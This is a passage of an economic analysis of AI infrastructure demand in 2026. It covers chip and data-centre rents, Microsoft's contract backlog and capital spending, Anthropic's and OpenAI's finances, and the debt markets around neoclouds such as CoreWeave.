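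These figures would be slow to show a fall in demand, because the building is a small part of a tenant's costs. A Blackwell chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, so the tenant pays roughly $180 a month in rent to house it. At $6.94 an hour, the chip brings in about $5,000 a month if it is always busy. Even if the price of renting chips halved, the tenant would earn more by keeping the space than by leaving. The tenant would probably leave only if it went bankrupt or its lease ended.

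Vacancy rates count space as occupied once someone has leased it, even if the chips inside are idle. The share of chips in use would therefore be a better early signal, but few providers publish it.

Comparing building rents with chip rents could show whether buildings or chips are scarcer. Morgan Stanley, quoted by Bryant, considers sites scarcer than chips. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think the shortage could move to chips, because 40 campuses with a combined capacity of more than 24 GW are at an advanced stage of construction and due in 2027. If Morgan Stanley is right, building rents should keep rising and chip makers may struggle to sell everything they produce. If the shortage moves to chips, space should become easier to find while chip rents stay high.

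A shortage of data-centre space can lower rental prices for older chips. BloombergNEF, cited by Bryant, suggests that owners could remove older chips from existing data centres to make room for Nvidia's latest models, which do more work with the same power. The removed chips would then be available for sale or rent at the height of the shortage.

### China's idle data centres

China is an example of overbuilding that has left capacity visibly empty. In *China built hundreds of AI data centers to catch the AI boom* (MIT Technology Review), Chen (2025) cited Chinese reports that up to 80% of the country's newly built computing capacity was unused. The monthly rent of a server with eight H100s had fallen from a peak of about 180,000 yuan to 75,000.

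That lower rent works out at about $1.80 per chip per hour, close to the price of a one-year contract in the United States at the time. The glut in one country was therefore evident from its idle capacity and how quickly rents fell, not from the level of rents alone.

The Chinese glut was partly a problem of quality and location. Local governments and inexperienced investors had put many of the sites in remote regions with cheap land and electricity. These sites could be adequate for training models, but they were too far from users for services that need a quick reply. American sites that developers chose mainly for their power supply could have the same problem.

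Chinese AI companies have since wanted more advanced computing than they can easily get at home. They were renting Nvidia chips in South-East Asia until the United States moved to block this in November 2026, as Parekh describes. The idle sites may still be empty despite this shortage, because a company training a large model has little use for a small cluster of older or mixed chips.

### Whether cheaper AI needs fewer chips

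AI companies charge business customers by the token, a piece of text that is usually a little shorter than a word. Token prices have been falling quickly. Silicon Data's index, which weights each model's price by usage, dropped from 80 cents per million tokens on 15 November 2026 to 65 cents six days later. The index can fall because providers cut prices or customers move to cheaper models.

Lower prices can raise total spending if customers respond by using much more. A related effect is the Jevons paradox, named after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in the nineteenth century that using coal more efficiently could increase the total amount used. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that the average price fell 39% in November. Use had to rise by 64% to keep spending level. It rose by 79%, and spending grew by 8%, after growing by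 40% in October.

Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, argues that investors should care about dollars rather than tokens. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the business payments company Ramp, told him that the firms using AI most were also slowing their spending most, because fairly cheap models can now do much of the work. This suggests that revenue may not keep pace with construction. Still, if spending kept growing by 8% a month, it would reach two and a half times its current level in a year.

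How many chips customers need depends on why tokens got cheaper. Phillips mentions both cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. In a price war, the AI company earns less from each token but needs as much computing as before to produce it, so 79% more tokens need 79% more chip time. If customers instead switch to models that need half as much computing per token, 79% more tokens need about 10% less chip time.

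Efficiency gains on this scale are plausible over a longer period. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. If that fall came entirely from needing less computing, and people used AI only for the same tasks, use would have to grow 13-fold a year to keep the existing chips busy. In practice people also move on to harder tasks. Chip rents rose between late August and November even as Anthropic's token prices fell by almost half, so new uses seem to have offset the savings until then.

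### The forecast of a shortage

The research firm IDC expects a worldwide shortage of AI capacity and sees the main risk as companies being unable to build fast enough to meet demand. Koetsier (2026), in *IDC*, reported this view on 4 December, just after the price cuts. Bank of America also expects demand to exceed supply through 2029, according to Tunguz (2026), in *The Beginning of Scarcity in AI*.

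The best argument for this forecast is that AI may be worth far more to its users than they pay for it. SemiAnalysis argued in the spring that if AI tools return 5 to 10 times their cost, rents could rise a long way before customers stopped paying. The sold-out chips and renewed contracts were consistent with that. But customers don't have to pay what a tool is worth to them if a cheaper one is good enough, and Kharazian's observation suggests that many are now choosing cheaper tools.

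A forecast of a shortage also needs to specify a price. Suppose customers want 60 GW of computing at $3 an hour and 35 GW at $6, and companies build 50 GW. There is a shortage at $3 and a surplus at $6. If the builders borrowed expecting rents to stay at $6, they could lose money even though the forecast of a shortage at $3 was right.

Another objection is that AI companies may be paying today's rents with investors' money. SemiAnalysis itself lists fundraising by Anthropic, OpenAI and smaller AI companies among the causes of the spring shortage. AI companies' revenue has grown fast, but falling token prices and rising chip rents squeeze their margins. A company that earns $5 from each hour of a chip it rents for $6 can keep renting only while investors cover the difference. The chip's owner still receives real income, but that income is weak evidence of final demand. Cahn (2026), an early-stage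 investor, writes in *Hope Amidst the AI Carnage* that he thinks AI is improving faster than ever but that the capital expenditure is unsustainable, partly because so much of the money circulates within the industry.

Short-term rents can also exaggerate changes in demand, because most large clusters are rented on long contracts. Suppose customers have reserved 90 of every 100 chips, leaving 10 for short-term rental. If the large AI companies then need 3 more chips, overall demand rises by only about 3%, but they take 30% of the available chips and the rent rises sharply. If they later hand back 3 chips, the rent can fall just as sharply. The rises of spring 2026 and the cuts of November may therefore overstate how much demand changed.

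### Signs that demand is falling

The H100's past rents give a rough baseline for a normal decline. The midpoint of the range for one-year rentals fell from $2.80 in early 2024 to $1.70 in October 2025, or about 26% a year, while use of AI was growing. If the rent had kept falling at that rate, it would be about $1.20 by the end of 2026. A return to $1.70 would therefore be no cause for alarm, but a one-year rent well below $1.20 would suggest that something other than newer chips was pushing it down.

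Rents of the newest chips are a better guide to demand, since no faster chip is competing with them yet. If they fell by 25% or more and stayed down for six to nine months, and the share of chips in use fell too, that would be strong evidence of falling demand. The B300's rent fell by almost that much, 24% in about six weeks, but it has not stayed down long enough, and the fall followed a steep rise. Token use was still growing quickly in November. If rents fall while the amount of computing in use keeps rising, new supply is the more likely cause.

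For buildings, the clearest warning of a bubble would be finished space that has power but no tenant. The share of space let before completion should fall before such space appears. That share was 74% in CBRE's markets in mid-2025, so a drop from 80% to about that level would not mean much, but a shortage of power or equipment would not easily explain a drop to 60%.

Spending on tokens is closer to final demand than either kind of rent. Several months of falling spending would be a bad sign even if the number of tokens kept rising, because builders have to repay their loans in dollars. Another simple test will come in early 2027, when SpaceX's 50,000 returned H200s become available. If customers rent them at around $5 an hour, demand for even the older chips will still be strong by the standards of the past two years.

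## Company accounts: spending, signed contracts and chips waiting for power

Unlike rents, company accounts also show what customers have promised to pay for computing in the future. At the end of September 2026, Microsoft had $677 billion of signed business still to deliver, according to its *FY27 Q1* results. That was 73% more than a year earlier and equal to about two years of its revenue. These contracts would be strong evidence against a bubble if all the customers were sure to pay, but OpenAI accounts for roughly a third or more of the total and relies partly on investors to pay its bills.

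### What a contract backlog measures

A contract backlog, which accountants call remaining performance obligations, is revenue that customers have signed for but the seller has not yet earned. If a customer agrees to rent $10 billion of computing a year for five years, the cloud company's backlog rises by $50 billion at signing, then falls by $10 billion a year as the company delivers the service. Microsoft's figure covers all its business products, so it includes ordinary software subscriptions as well as AI. It leaves out customers who pay as they go.

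Much of the contracted revenue is years away. Microsoft (2026) told investors in July that it would earn roughly 30% of its backlog, or about $200 billion, within 12 months. That part had grown 37% in a year, while the part due later had grown 112%, so revenue more than a year away made up about four fifths of the backlog's growth. The shortage may lengthen contracts by leading worried customers to reserve chips years ahead.

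Despite its annual growth, the backlog was also nearly flat last quarter, at $678 billion in June and $677 billion in September. Microsoft earns roughly $50 billion of it each quarter, so it must have signed about that much in new contracts. AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*, a summary of the October call with analysts, reports that new contracts were down 12% from a year earlier, mainly because the earlier quarter had included some very large commitments to Azure. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, had warned in July that OpenAI's contracts would make these growth rates volatile. Once the year-earlier figure also includes those contracts, growth in the backlog will probably drop sharply even if other customers keep signing at the same pace.

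### How much OpenAI and Anthropic owe

The growth rates that Microsoft gave in July imply that OpenAI accounts for at least 32% of its backlog. The backlog had grown 84% in a year, from about $368 billion to $678 billion, but only 25% without OpenAI. If OpenAI had owed nothing in June 2025, the other customers' part would have grown from $368 billion to about $460 billion, leaving nearly $218 billion for OpenAI. If OpenAI already owed something then, its present share is larger.

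Anthropic has committed to spend at least $44.9 billion on Microsoft's computing between November 2026 and May 2033, whether or not it uses the capacity, according to its share prospectus, as reported in *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026). That equals about 7% of Microsoft's backlog. If the backlog already includes the full commitment, the two AI companies account for about two fifths of it or more.

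OpenAI is a much smaller part of Microsoft's current business. The next table compares three measures. The total revenue figure comes from Bishop (2026), *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, and the AI revenue figure comes from Corden (2026), *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*.

| Measure of Microsoft's business | OpenAI's share |
|---|---|
| Total revenue, September 2026 quarter | About 11% |
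| Revenue from AI | About 70% |
| Contract backlog, June 2026 | At least 32% |

Microsoft also says that nearly 90% of its cloud revenue in the year to June came from customers other than the companies that develop the most advanced models. This is consistent with Corden's 70%, because most cloud revenue still has little to do with AI. Microsoft could therefore survive losing OpenAI, but many of its new data centres would be left without the customer they were built for.

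OpenAI also contributes a good deal to Azure's growth. It brought Microsoft $24.1 billion in the year to June 2026, including a share of OpenAI's revenue (Prior, 2026, *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*). The quarterly amount rose from an average of $6 billion in that year to $10 billion in the September quarter. Over the same period, Azure's quarterly revenue rose from an average of about $25 billion to $33.2 billion. OpenAI could therefore account for up to half of Azure's increase, depending on how much of its money paid for Azure.

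A cloud company's backlog can be legally sound and still depend on investors continuing to fund its customers. Suppose an AI company agrees to pay a cloud company $20 billion a year for five years. It earns $12 billion a year from its own customers and has $7 billion a year of other costs, so it can pay $5 billion of the annual bill itself and must raise the other $15 billion from investors. The cloud company reports a backlog of $100 billion and borrows to build the data centres. If the investors stop after two years, the AI company has paid $40 billion and can cover only $15 billion of the remaining $60 billion.

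The cloud company could try to rent the space to somebody else, as the landlord at Narvik did when OpenAI withdrew. But investors who stop funding one AI company may stop funding its competitors at the same time, leaving few tenants to replace it.

Smaller suppliers are more exposed to the loss of a single customer. Nscale's contract with Anthropic is worth $44.6 billion, almost the same as Anthropic's minimum commitment to Microsoft. Microsoft earns that much in about six weeks, but Nscale's future could depend on this one customer.

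Adding up different companies' backlogs would exaggerate demand, because several companies can count the same computing capacity. For example, Microsoft's contract for the New Jersey site counts towards Nebius's future revenue. If Microsoft rents that capacity to an AI company under a long contract, that contract also appears in Microsoft's backlog. Both contracts cover the same chips, and the money for both has to come from the AI company.

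Microsoft also owns stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, so their value affects its profits. Its net income rose 32% in the year to the September quarter, but only 18% without the effect of its OpenAI investment. In the June quarter it recorded a $3.2 billion gain on Anthropic. If investors become less enthusiastic about AI, Microsoft's stakes could therefore lose value just as its customers find it harder to pay.

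Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, seems aware of the danger of relying on a few buyers. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*, quotes him dismissing growth that comes from "like four customers who buy a lot of capacity from you". He was apparently criticising competitors, and said he preferred a broad base of business customers. There is some evidence that Microsoft is moving towards that, since all the growth in its backlog between March and June came from customers that do not develop leading AI models.

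### Whether demand really exceeds capacity

Microsoft's managers have said for several quarters that customers want more computing than the company can supply. In mid-2025 Amy Hood, the finance chief, expected the shortage to ease during the financial year that began that July, but by October she had changed her mind, according to Directions on Microsoft (2025). A year later she told analysts, "We still have demand that exceeds supply." Such statements are easy to make and encourage investors, so they need checking against figures that managers have less freedom to choose.

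If every chip is busy, a cloud company's revenue should grow about as fast as its capacity, unless prices change or the company gets more work out of each chip. Microsoft plans to roughly double its capacity in two years, which is about 41% a year. Azure's revenue grew 41% in the financial year to June 2026. The comparison is rough because Microsoft's total capacity also serves its own products, but if large numbers of chips were idle, revenue would probably have grown more slowly than capacity.

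Growth has since accelerated to 48%, and Microsoft, which attributes much of the improvement to efficiency, forecasts 49 to 50% for the last quarter of 2026. According to AlphaSense, Microsoft's Foundry service, which businesses use to build AI applications, earned more than three times as much as a year earlier, partly because Microsoft gave customers more of its capacity and earned more from each token. Hood said in July that Azure sold the extra computing from efficiency gains within the same quarter. One would expect this if customers were waiting, because if chips were already idle, more efficient software would mostly have left more of them idle.

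The evidence from ordinary businesses is good but weaker. Excluding OpenAI, Microsoft's backlog grew 25% in the year to June and its new contracts grew 18%, both much more slowly than Azure's revenue. Businesses may be paying as they go, and they may also be less certain than the AI companies that they will need so much computing in three years.

Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, had more than 30 million paid business seats in July, up from 20 million a quarter earlier. In October Microsoft gave no new total, and instead reported that the number of customers paying for Copilot by use had grown more than 75% in a quarter. The new measure may reflect a change in the business, since Microsoft has started to charge by use, but the 75% is hard to interpret without the starting number of customers.

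These figures don't measure how much computing customers would buy at a higher price. Microsoft sells a lot of computing under contracts signed in earlier years, and if those prices are now below the market rate, some of the queue exists because Azure is cheap. The memory shortage has also raised Microsoft's costs. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that in April Microsoft expected to spend $190 billion in 2026, up 61%, and attributed about $25 billion of that to more expensive memory and other components. So roughly a third of the planned $72 billion increase would cover higher prices rather than more capacity.

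### Why Microsoft spent less than it forecast

In the July call, Hood forecast capital expenditure of "over $50 billion" for the September quarter. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion, more than $4.8 billion below that forecast. Herrera reports that Hood told analysts in October that the figure reflected delays in capacity Microsoft had expected from other companies.

Microsoft's planned spending for the whole of 2026 has fallen by $20 billion since April, mostly because of a change in accounting.

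| When | Plan for 2026 | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | $190 billion | |
| July 2026 | About $175 billion | More leases no longer count as capital expenditure |
| October 2026 | About $170 billion | Outside capacity arrived late |

The accounting change came in July, when Microsoft extended the assumed life of its data centres from 15 to 25 years. A lease that covers most of a building's useful life is much like a purchase, so accountants call it a finance lease, and Microsoft includes it in capital expenditure. A 15-year lease used to cover a data centre's whole assumed life but now covers only 60% of it, so it can count as an operating lease, which Microsoft excludes from capital expenditure even though it still has to pay the same rent.

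The October reduction is different because $5 billion of spending did not happen when expected. Leases generally enter the accounts when the tenant can start using the space or equipment, so if a supplier delivers in January instead of September, the spending also moves to January. A cut would have meant that Microsoft had decided to own or rent less computing, and the spending would never appear in the accounts.

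Several details support Microsoft's explanation. It expects to spend more than $50 billion in the last quarter of 2026, and AlphaSense reports that Microsoft expects spending to accelerate in the first half of 2027 as the late capacity arrives. Azure's growth also beat the forecast of about 45%, even though Azure had less capacity to sell than planned. Microsoft's spending had also fallen short earlier, in the March quarter, when it spent $31.9 billion, $3 billion less than analysts expected. It then announced a plan for the year that was $35 billion above their forecasts.

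Microsoft's purchases are probably the best evidence. Hood said in July that in a glut the company would first slow its purchases of processors, and could also postpone construction. In the June quarter Microsoft spent about $27 billion on short-lived assets, mainly processors, which was about two thirds of its $41 billion total. In the September quarter it spent $34 billion on them, about three quarters of the total. The spending that Hood said would fall first was therefore rising, although higher memory prices explain some of the increase and Microsoft must have ordered many of these chips months earlier.

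One of the late suppliers is IREN, a neocloud with a large campus in Texas. Moadel (2026), in *IREN Sinks 9% After Report Links It to Microsoft's AI Spending Delay*, writes that a press report linked the shortfall to this site. The Russian trade publication ServerNews (2026) reports that Business Insider also used satellite images to trace the problem to neoclouds' building sites.

IREN has moved its target of more than $4 billion a year in AI revenue from the end of 2026 to January 2027, or possibly the end of February. It blames a customer's design change as well as its suppliers' schedules. IREN did not name the customer, but CNBC reported that Microsoft had asked for better networking equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026). If so, Microsoft helped cause a delay that it described to investors as somebody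 else's late delivery. A customer that was losing interest would probably not pay for an upgrade, though it might welcome the extra time.

The delay matters far more to IREN. Its AI business brought in $200 million in the September quarter, or $800 million a year at that rate, so it needs to grow fivefold to reach the target of $4 billion a year. At that full rate, each month of delay would postpone more than $330 million of revenue.

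Microsoft is also reviewing projects that involve the outside suppliers IREN, Nebius and Nscale, dropping some that it considers risky and debating whether to sign new contracts, according to EconoTimes' *IREN and Microsoft Revise Texas Data Center Schedule; Delays Possible* (2026). CNBC's sources said in early November that Microsoft had not decided which providers to stop using. A customer that has waited months for late deliveries has good reason to prefer more reliable builders, but it could also use the delays as an excuse to reduce its commitments.

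As with the leases Microsoft dropped in 2025, readers can tell a delay from a cut by checking whether the company gets the capacity elsewhere. The missing $5 billion should also appear in its accounts for the first half of 2027. If it doesn't, and Microsoft's forecasts for later quarters also fall, the company will have turned the delay into a cut.

### Amazon's stored racks

Late power can leave a company with computers it can't use. In October 2026 Business Insider reported that Amazon accepts racks of Nvidia's GB300 chips before it is ready to install them, under a process called Early Rack Receipt. According to *Bubble or Boom?* (Sterling, 2026), emails from August mentioned about $5 billion of these racks, with roughly $3 billion more to come each month. Amazon replied that it is routine, and "best practice", to keep hardware near the sites where it will be used.

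Epoch AI estimates that hardware costs $30 billion per gigawatt, so $5 billion buys the computers for about 170 megawatts. The $5 billion is a little over 2% of Amazon's planned spending for 2026. The monthly figure is more significant, since $3 billion a month is $36 billion a year, or about a sixth of the plan. But racks also leave storage as sites open, and Amazon has not disclosed how many are waiting or for how long. A two-week wait for each rack would be ordinary logistics, while a six-month wait would suggest that power or buildings were well behind schedule.

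Keeping $5 billion of racks idle costs $100 million a month at Epoch AI's figure of 24 cents a year per dollar of servers, even though the warehouse itself costs little. A company that expected weak demand would not want to pay this. Amazon might pay it if it feared chips would be harder to get later, or if it had agreed to take delivery on fixed dates and the sites were not ready.

Microsoft says it cut the time between the delivery of new AI chips and their first use by nearly half in the year to June, and by about another 20% for GB300s in the following quarter. These figures cover only its largest regions, where power and buildings were presumably ready. They also exclude chips that Microsoft has not yet accepted because a supplier's site is late.

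### How a power shortage becomes a chip surplus

Morgan Stanley estimates that data centres in the United States will have 32 GW less power than they need through 2028, a shortfall of 34%, according to Reuters. That implies a need for about 94 GW and a supply of about 62 GW. The estimate of need is based on expected chip sales, so the shortfall of power could also be seen as a surplus of chips. At $30 billion per gigawatt, the hardware for 32 GW would cost about $960 billion.

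Manufacturers will probably not sell that much hardware to companies with nowhere to put it. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in August that customers secure land, power and buildings two to three years ahead. If he is right, customers can foresee most of the shortage and order fewer chips. The risk of idle chips is greater when power a customer was counting on arrives late, because the chips may already be on their way by then.

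Suppose a cloud company expects power for 1 GW of new computers every quarter and orders chips to match, but the utilities deliver only 0.7 GW. After three quarters, the company has chips for 0.9 GW in storage. In the fourth quarter, it fills all its new sites from storage and buys nothing. In the fifth, it uses the last 0.2 GW and buys 0.5 GW, and from then on it buys 0.7 GW a quarter. The chip maker's sales fall from 1 GW a quarter to zero and then recover only partly, although AI users wanted the full 1 GW every quarter.

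Unlike a surplus caused by weak demand, this one would leave new chips unsold while chips already running stayed busy and their rents held up. Some of the unsold servers that The Information reported in November could be part of this surplus, but chip rents fell at the same time, which suggests that power was not the only problem.

Stored chips also lose value, and by the September quarter Microsoft was already receiving the first of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips. A company with GB300s in a warehouse may have to choose between using scarce power to run these older chips and selling them at a loss. Amazon can afford that loss more easily than a neocloud that borrowed to buy the chips.

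### What Anthropic and OpenAI earn

The AI companies' own revenue shows more directly whether users will pay for the computing. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, Fortune reported in November. Growth over the previous quarter slowed to about 47%, from about 144%. These rates imply that the quarterly increase also shrank in dollars, from about $6.8 billion to about $5.4 billion.

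Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit in the second quarter, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. Companies usually accept such contracts when customers are waiting and cheaper long-term capacity is not ready, so the loss is some evidence of a shortage. The high price of short-term computing may also help explain why Anthropic is giving up 50,000 of the chips it rents from SpaceX. If cheaper capacity is about to arrive, leaving a costly contract makes sense even when demand is growing.

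Anthropic's operating loss that quarter was about 3% of revenue, so customers paid for nearly all of its operating costs. This weakens the argument that investors are paying today's rents. The net loss was far larger, at $23.3 billion, but most of it was an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares.

Anthropic's future spending commitments are a greater worry. They total about $895 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure. If Anthropic had to pay them evenly over seven years, about the length of its Microsoft contract, it would owe $128 billion a year. Its third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year. If revenue kept growing by 47% a quarter, annualised revenue would pass $128 billion in two quarters, but at 5% a quarter that would take more than three years. Anthropic can use money from its November share sale in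 the meantime, but the whole sale was worth about $81 billion, less than a tenth of the commitments.

When Anthropic published its prospectus, Fortune also noted that these contracts bind Anthropic while its own customers can leave at any time. That mismatch would matter less if Anthropic's suppliers could rent the same chips to others. But if many customers left at once, the most likely reason would be that they had found cheaper models. Those models might need less computing, in which case other tenants might need fewer chips too.

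OpenAI's recent results seem weaker. Press reports in April 2026 described missed targets, and in December Fortune relayed a report that its revenue growth had stalled. Stalled growth would be a serious problem for a company that paid Microsoft $10 billion in one quarter. Even at that rate, OpenAI would take more than five years to pay the $218 billion or more it owes Microsoft alone, and it has also promised to rent from Oracle and others.

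OpenAI's growth can slow even if people want as much AI as before. Some of its customers have probably moved to Anthropic, which would leave final demand unchanged and shift the risk from one group of suppliers to another. Microsoft supplies both companies, so its accounts offer a way to check whether demand has weakened. If OpenAI's payments level off and Azure still grows by the 49 to 50% that Microsoft forecasts, other customers must be taking up the capacity. If Azure's growth falls well short and Microsoft can't attribute the shortfall to late buildings or missing power, the more likely explanation is that spending by OpenAI, its largest AI customer, has been masking weaker demand from other customers.

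## Bond, loan and share prices of the companies that build

In June 2026 the neocloud CoreWeave sold bonds paying 9.675% a year. By mid-October their yield had risen to about 15%, according to Reuters figures in EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026). The yield is the yearly return to someone who buys at the current price and receives every payment, so it rises when the price falls. A six-year bond paying 9.675% yields 15% when its price is about 80 cents on the dollar. CoreWeave's lenders had clearly lost confidence, but the yield alone doesn't show whether they doubted the demand for AI, the company's ability to open sites on time, or its ability to carry so much debt.

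### How a delay becomes a loss

Suppose a developer is building a $40 billion site, of which $25 billion is chips, and has borrowed $28 billion at 8%. It owes about $187 million a month in interest. If the chips have already arrived, they lose value in storage, and writing off their $25 billion cost evenly over five years adds about $417 million a month. Each month of delay then costs roughly $600 million. Six months would cost $3.6 billion, or 30% of the $12 billion the owners invested.

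Only the interest is a cash payment. The owner's loss on the chips depends on the customer's contract. If the customer has promised a fixed rent for five years from opening day, the owner collects the same rent later, and the loss appears only when the contract ends and the chips are six months older than planned. An owner who rents at market prices loses money sooner, because newer chips are already on the market when the site opens.

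The loss is much smaller if the developer has not yet bought the chips. With 70% of the other $15 billion borrowed at the same rate, interest is $70 million a month, and no chips are ageing in a warehouse. Penalties can be larger than either cost. If the customer pays $10 billion a year and gets one free day for each day of delay, a month's delay costs the developer another $830 million.

A delay can also cut off funding for the rest of the project. Hoffman (2026), in *AI's financial Jenga towers start to wobble*, describes financing that combines loans, insurance policies and milestone payments, so one failure can expose several backers to losses. If a lender releases the next payment only when the substation works, a late substation can stop work on buildings that do not need power yet.

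Loans often require the borrower's income to exceed its debt payments by some margin. Suppose the margin is 20% and a company expects a monthly income of $130 million against payments of $100 million, which passes comfortably. If a quarter of its capacity is late, its income falls to $97.5 million and it fails the test, even though customers are using every chip it has switched on. *Sell-Side Has CRWV Wrong*, an investor's case for a trade against CoreWeave's shares, says such tests begin in June and October 2027 for two of CoreWeave's loans, and that $6.7 billion of its debt is due for repayment in 2026.

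### Long leases and customers who can leave

Parekh, citing the New York Times, reports that CoreWeave leases data centres for 15 years or more but rents out the computing power for shorter terms. Some investors compare CoreWeave to WeWork, which took long leases on offices and sublet them for short periods. CoreWeave rejects the comparison.

The mismatch is a risk, though the building is the smaller part of it. If a neocloud pays $200 million a year for a building and its customer leaves after five years of a 15-year lease, the neocloud still owes $2 billion in rent. But housing a chip costs little compared with what the chip earns, so even a new customer paying much lower rates could cover the lease. Debt on the chips is more dangerous if it outlasts the customer's contract. CoreWeave's Nick Robbins told The Information that older Nvidia chips such as the V100 and A100 still earn strong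 returns well beyond their expected life. He has an interest in saying so, but the high H100 rents of 2026 support his claim, at least while newer chips are scarce.

Some customers can leave much earlier if a site is late. Anthropic, for example, can leave Nscale if a large project in West Virginia is delayed, according to Parekh. In August Nscale had about 25,000 advanced chips running, out of nearly 500,000 planned.

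This right is valuable to Anthropic because it can wait to see where rents go. If the site is late, Anthropic can leave and rent more cheaply elsewhere if rents have fallen, or stay at the old price if they have risen. So a customer that leaves after a missed date may be leaving because demand has weakened, even though the delay gave it the right to leave.

Nscale seems to have lost one large customer already. In October the Telegraph reported that Microsoft had pulled out of the Loughton site, where grid power was by then not expected until the 2030s. Nscale says its relationship with Microsoft is unchanged. The report came at a bad time for Nscale, which was preparing to sell up to $3 billion of shares and relies on the two customers for about 85% of its contracts.

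### Credit markets in 2026

Investors were eager to lend to AI companies in the spring. On 31 March CoreWeave closed an $8.5 billion loan facility backed by its Nvidia chips, The Information reports. On 9 April it expanded a $14 billion contract with Meta by $21 billion. It then offered $4.25 billion of bonds and convertible securities, and quickly added another $1 billion. The following week it sold $1 billion more without the usual investor meetings.

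There were early signs of strain. By late April one of CoreWeave's notes had fallen to a record low, though that was still 98.63 cents on the dollar, according to Treasury & Risk (2026). The price of credit default swaps on Oracle was also rising. These swaps work like insurance. The buyer pays a yearly fee, and the seller pays out if the borrower defaults.

The fee gives a rough estimate of the chance of default. If lenders usually recover 40 cents on the dollar after a default, they lose 60, so a fee of 2.12% a year implies a default chance of about 3.5% a year. The next table applies that calculation over five years. The first Oracle figure comes from Axios' *Investors sour on Big Tech debt amid AI arms race* (2025), the second from Treasury & Risk and the third from Axios' *The growing jitters over hyperscaler debt*. The CoreWeave figure comes from EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Shares Fall 25%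 While Credit Swaps Top 1,000 Basis Points* (2026).

| Borrower and date | Yearly cost of insuring debt for five years | Implied chance of default within five years |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle, November 2025 | 0.80% | 6% |
| Oracle, late April 2026 | 1.77% | 14% |
| Oracle, July 2026 | 2.12%, a record | 16% |
| CoreWeave, mid-October 2026 | More than 10% | About 60% |

The CoreWeave result is close to the figure in the New York Times, which reported that bond investors were pricing in a more than 60% chance of missed payments. But these percentages are probably too high as forecasts, because swap prices also include a profit for the sellers for taking the risk. S&P Global's *What Do Credit Default Swaps in the Technology Sector Signal* (2026) similarly notes that a higher swap price does not mean default is imminent.

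Companies kept borrowing into the summer, but bond buyers were becoming choosier. Goldman Sachs counted $489 billion of AI-related bonds and loans by late July, compared with $322 billion in all of 2025. According to *The AI boom is increasingly built on debt* (Ma, 2026), Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, found that investors placed nearly $5 of orders for each dollar of hyperscaler bonds in February but less than $2 in July. Amazon had to offer up to 0.21 percentage points of extra yield on its longest bonds in July.

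New AI debt worldwide then fell 80%, from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September, according to Parekh. Interest rates were also rising. By early October the US government was paying more than 5.3% to borrow for ten years, according to *Credit Crunch* (Zitron, 2026). Other borrowers have to pay more than the government.

CoreWeave's shares fell 25% in the week to 16 October and another 11.7% the week after. By then, according to the economist Dean Baker, its long-term debt yielded more than 16% and Oracle's nearly 9% (*The Big Problem With AI*, 2026). Baker treats any debt yielding more than 8% as junk, but junk properly means debt with a low credit rating. With government debt yielding over 5%, a yield of 8% is less alarming than it would have been when rates were low.

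The trouble affected companies hoping to sell shares. SB Energy, a developer mostly owned by the Japanese investment group SoftBank, put its planned share sale on hold, according to a Financial Times report that Parekh cites. The sale would have valued the company at $50 billion. SB Energy has not yet completed a data centre. It has $430 billion of contracted future revenue, mostly from OpenAI, and needs $174 billion to build what it has promised.

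Bankers hoped for a recovery in November, usually one of the busiest months for company bonds, according to a Bloomberg article relayed by the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn (2026). The recovery seems to have been partial at best. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) puts borrowing at $599 billion for the year to late November. If that is comparable with Goldman's figure for July, companies borrowed about $110 billion over the following four months, or about $27 billion a month, compared with about $70 billion a month earlier in the year. A Federal Reserve measure gives a total of more than $680 billion, but it covers a different set of deals.

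Share investors were more enthusiastic. On 19 November Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in the largest initial share sale ever. The shares opened 34% above the offer price, and the company ended the day worth roughly $1.76 trillion, according to Global Rift's *The AI Boom Has a Payback Problem, Not a Demand Problem* (2026). Fortune reported that the shares fell below the offer price within a week, but by 4 December they were about 45% above it.

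Share and bond prices can move in opposite directions because lenders are owed the same amount however well a company does. *Tech giants swing from AI darlings to debt doubts* (Axios, 2025) explains that lenders only need their money back with interest. Suppose a company owes $20 billion and has a 90% chance of being worth $100 billion and a 10% chance of being worth nothing. Its shares are worth $72 billion and its debt $18 billion. If it takes a bigger gamble, with a 70% chance of being worth $200 billion and a 30% chance of being worth nothing, the value of its shares rises to $126 billion and the value of its debt falls to $14 billion. Anthropic's successful sale therefore does not show that CoreWeave's lenders were wrong to worry.

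### What the prices measure

The amount of new debt probably explains most of the weakness in the summer. Ma quotes JPMorgan's strategists as saying that investors were trying to price in "an accelerating pace of issuance". Strategists in *AI bond deluge tests credit market's appetite* (Baird-Remba, 2026) complain that AI companies borrow year after year and give little warning. A fund that already owns plenty of Amazon bonds wants a higher yield to buy more, even if it is certain that Amazon will repay them. Orders for other highly rated companies' bonds fell far less over the same months, so investors had not lost interest in bonds generally.

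New debt is a less likely explanation for CoreWeave's fall in October, because AI companies had cut their borrowing by 80% in September. Investors may have been worried about future borrowing instead. Bloomberg's analysts expect a group of hyperscalers and neoclouds to spend nearly $4.5 trillion on AI infrastructure over the next three years.

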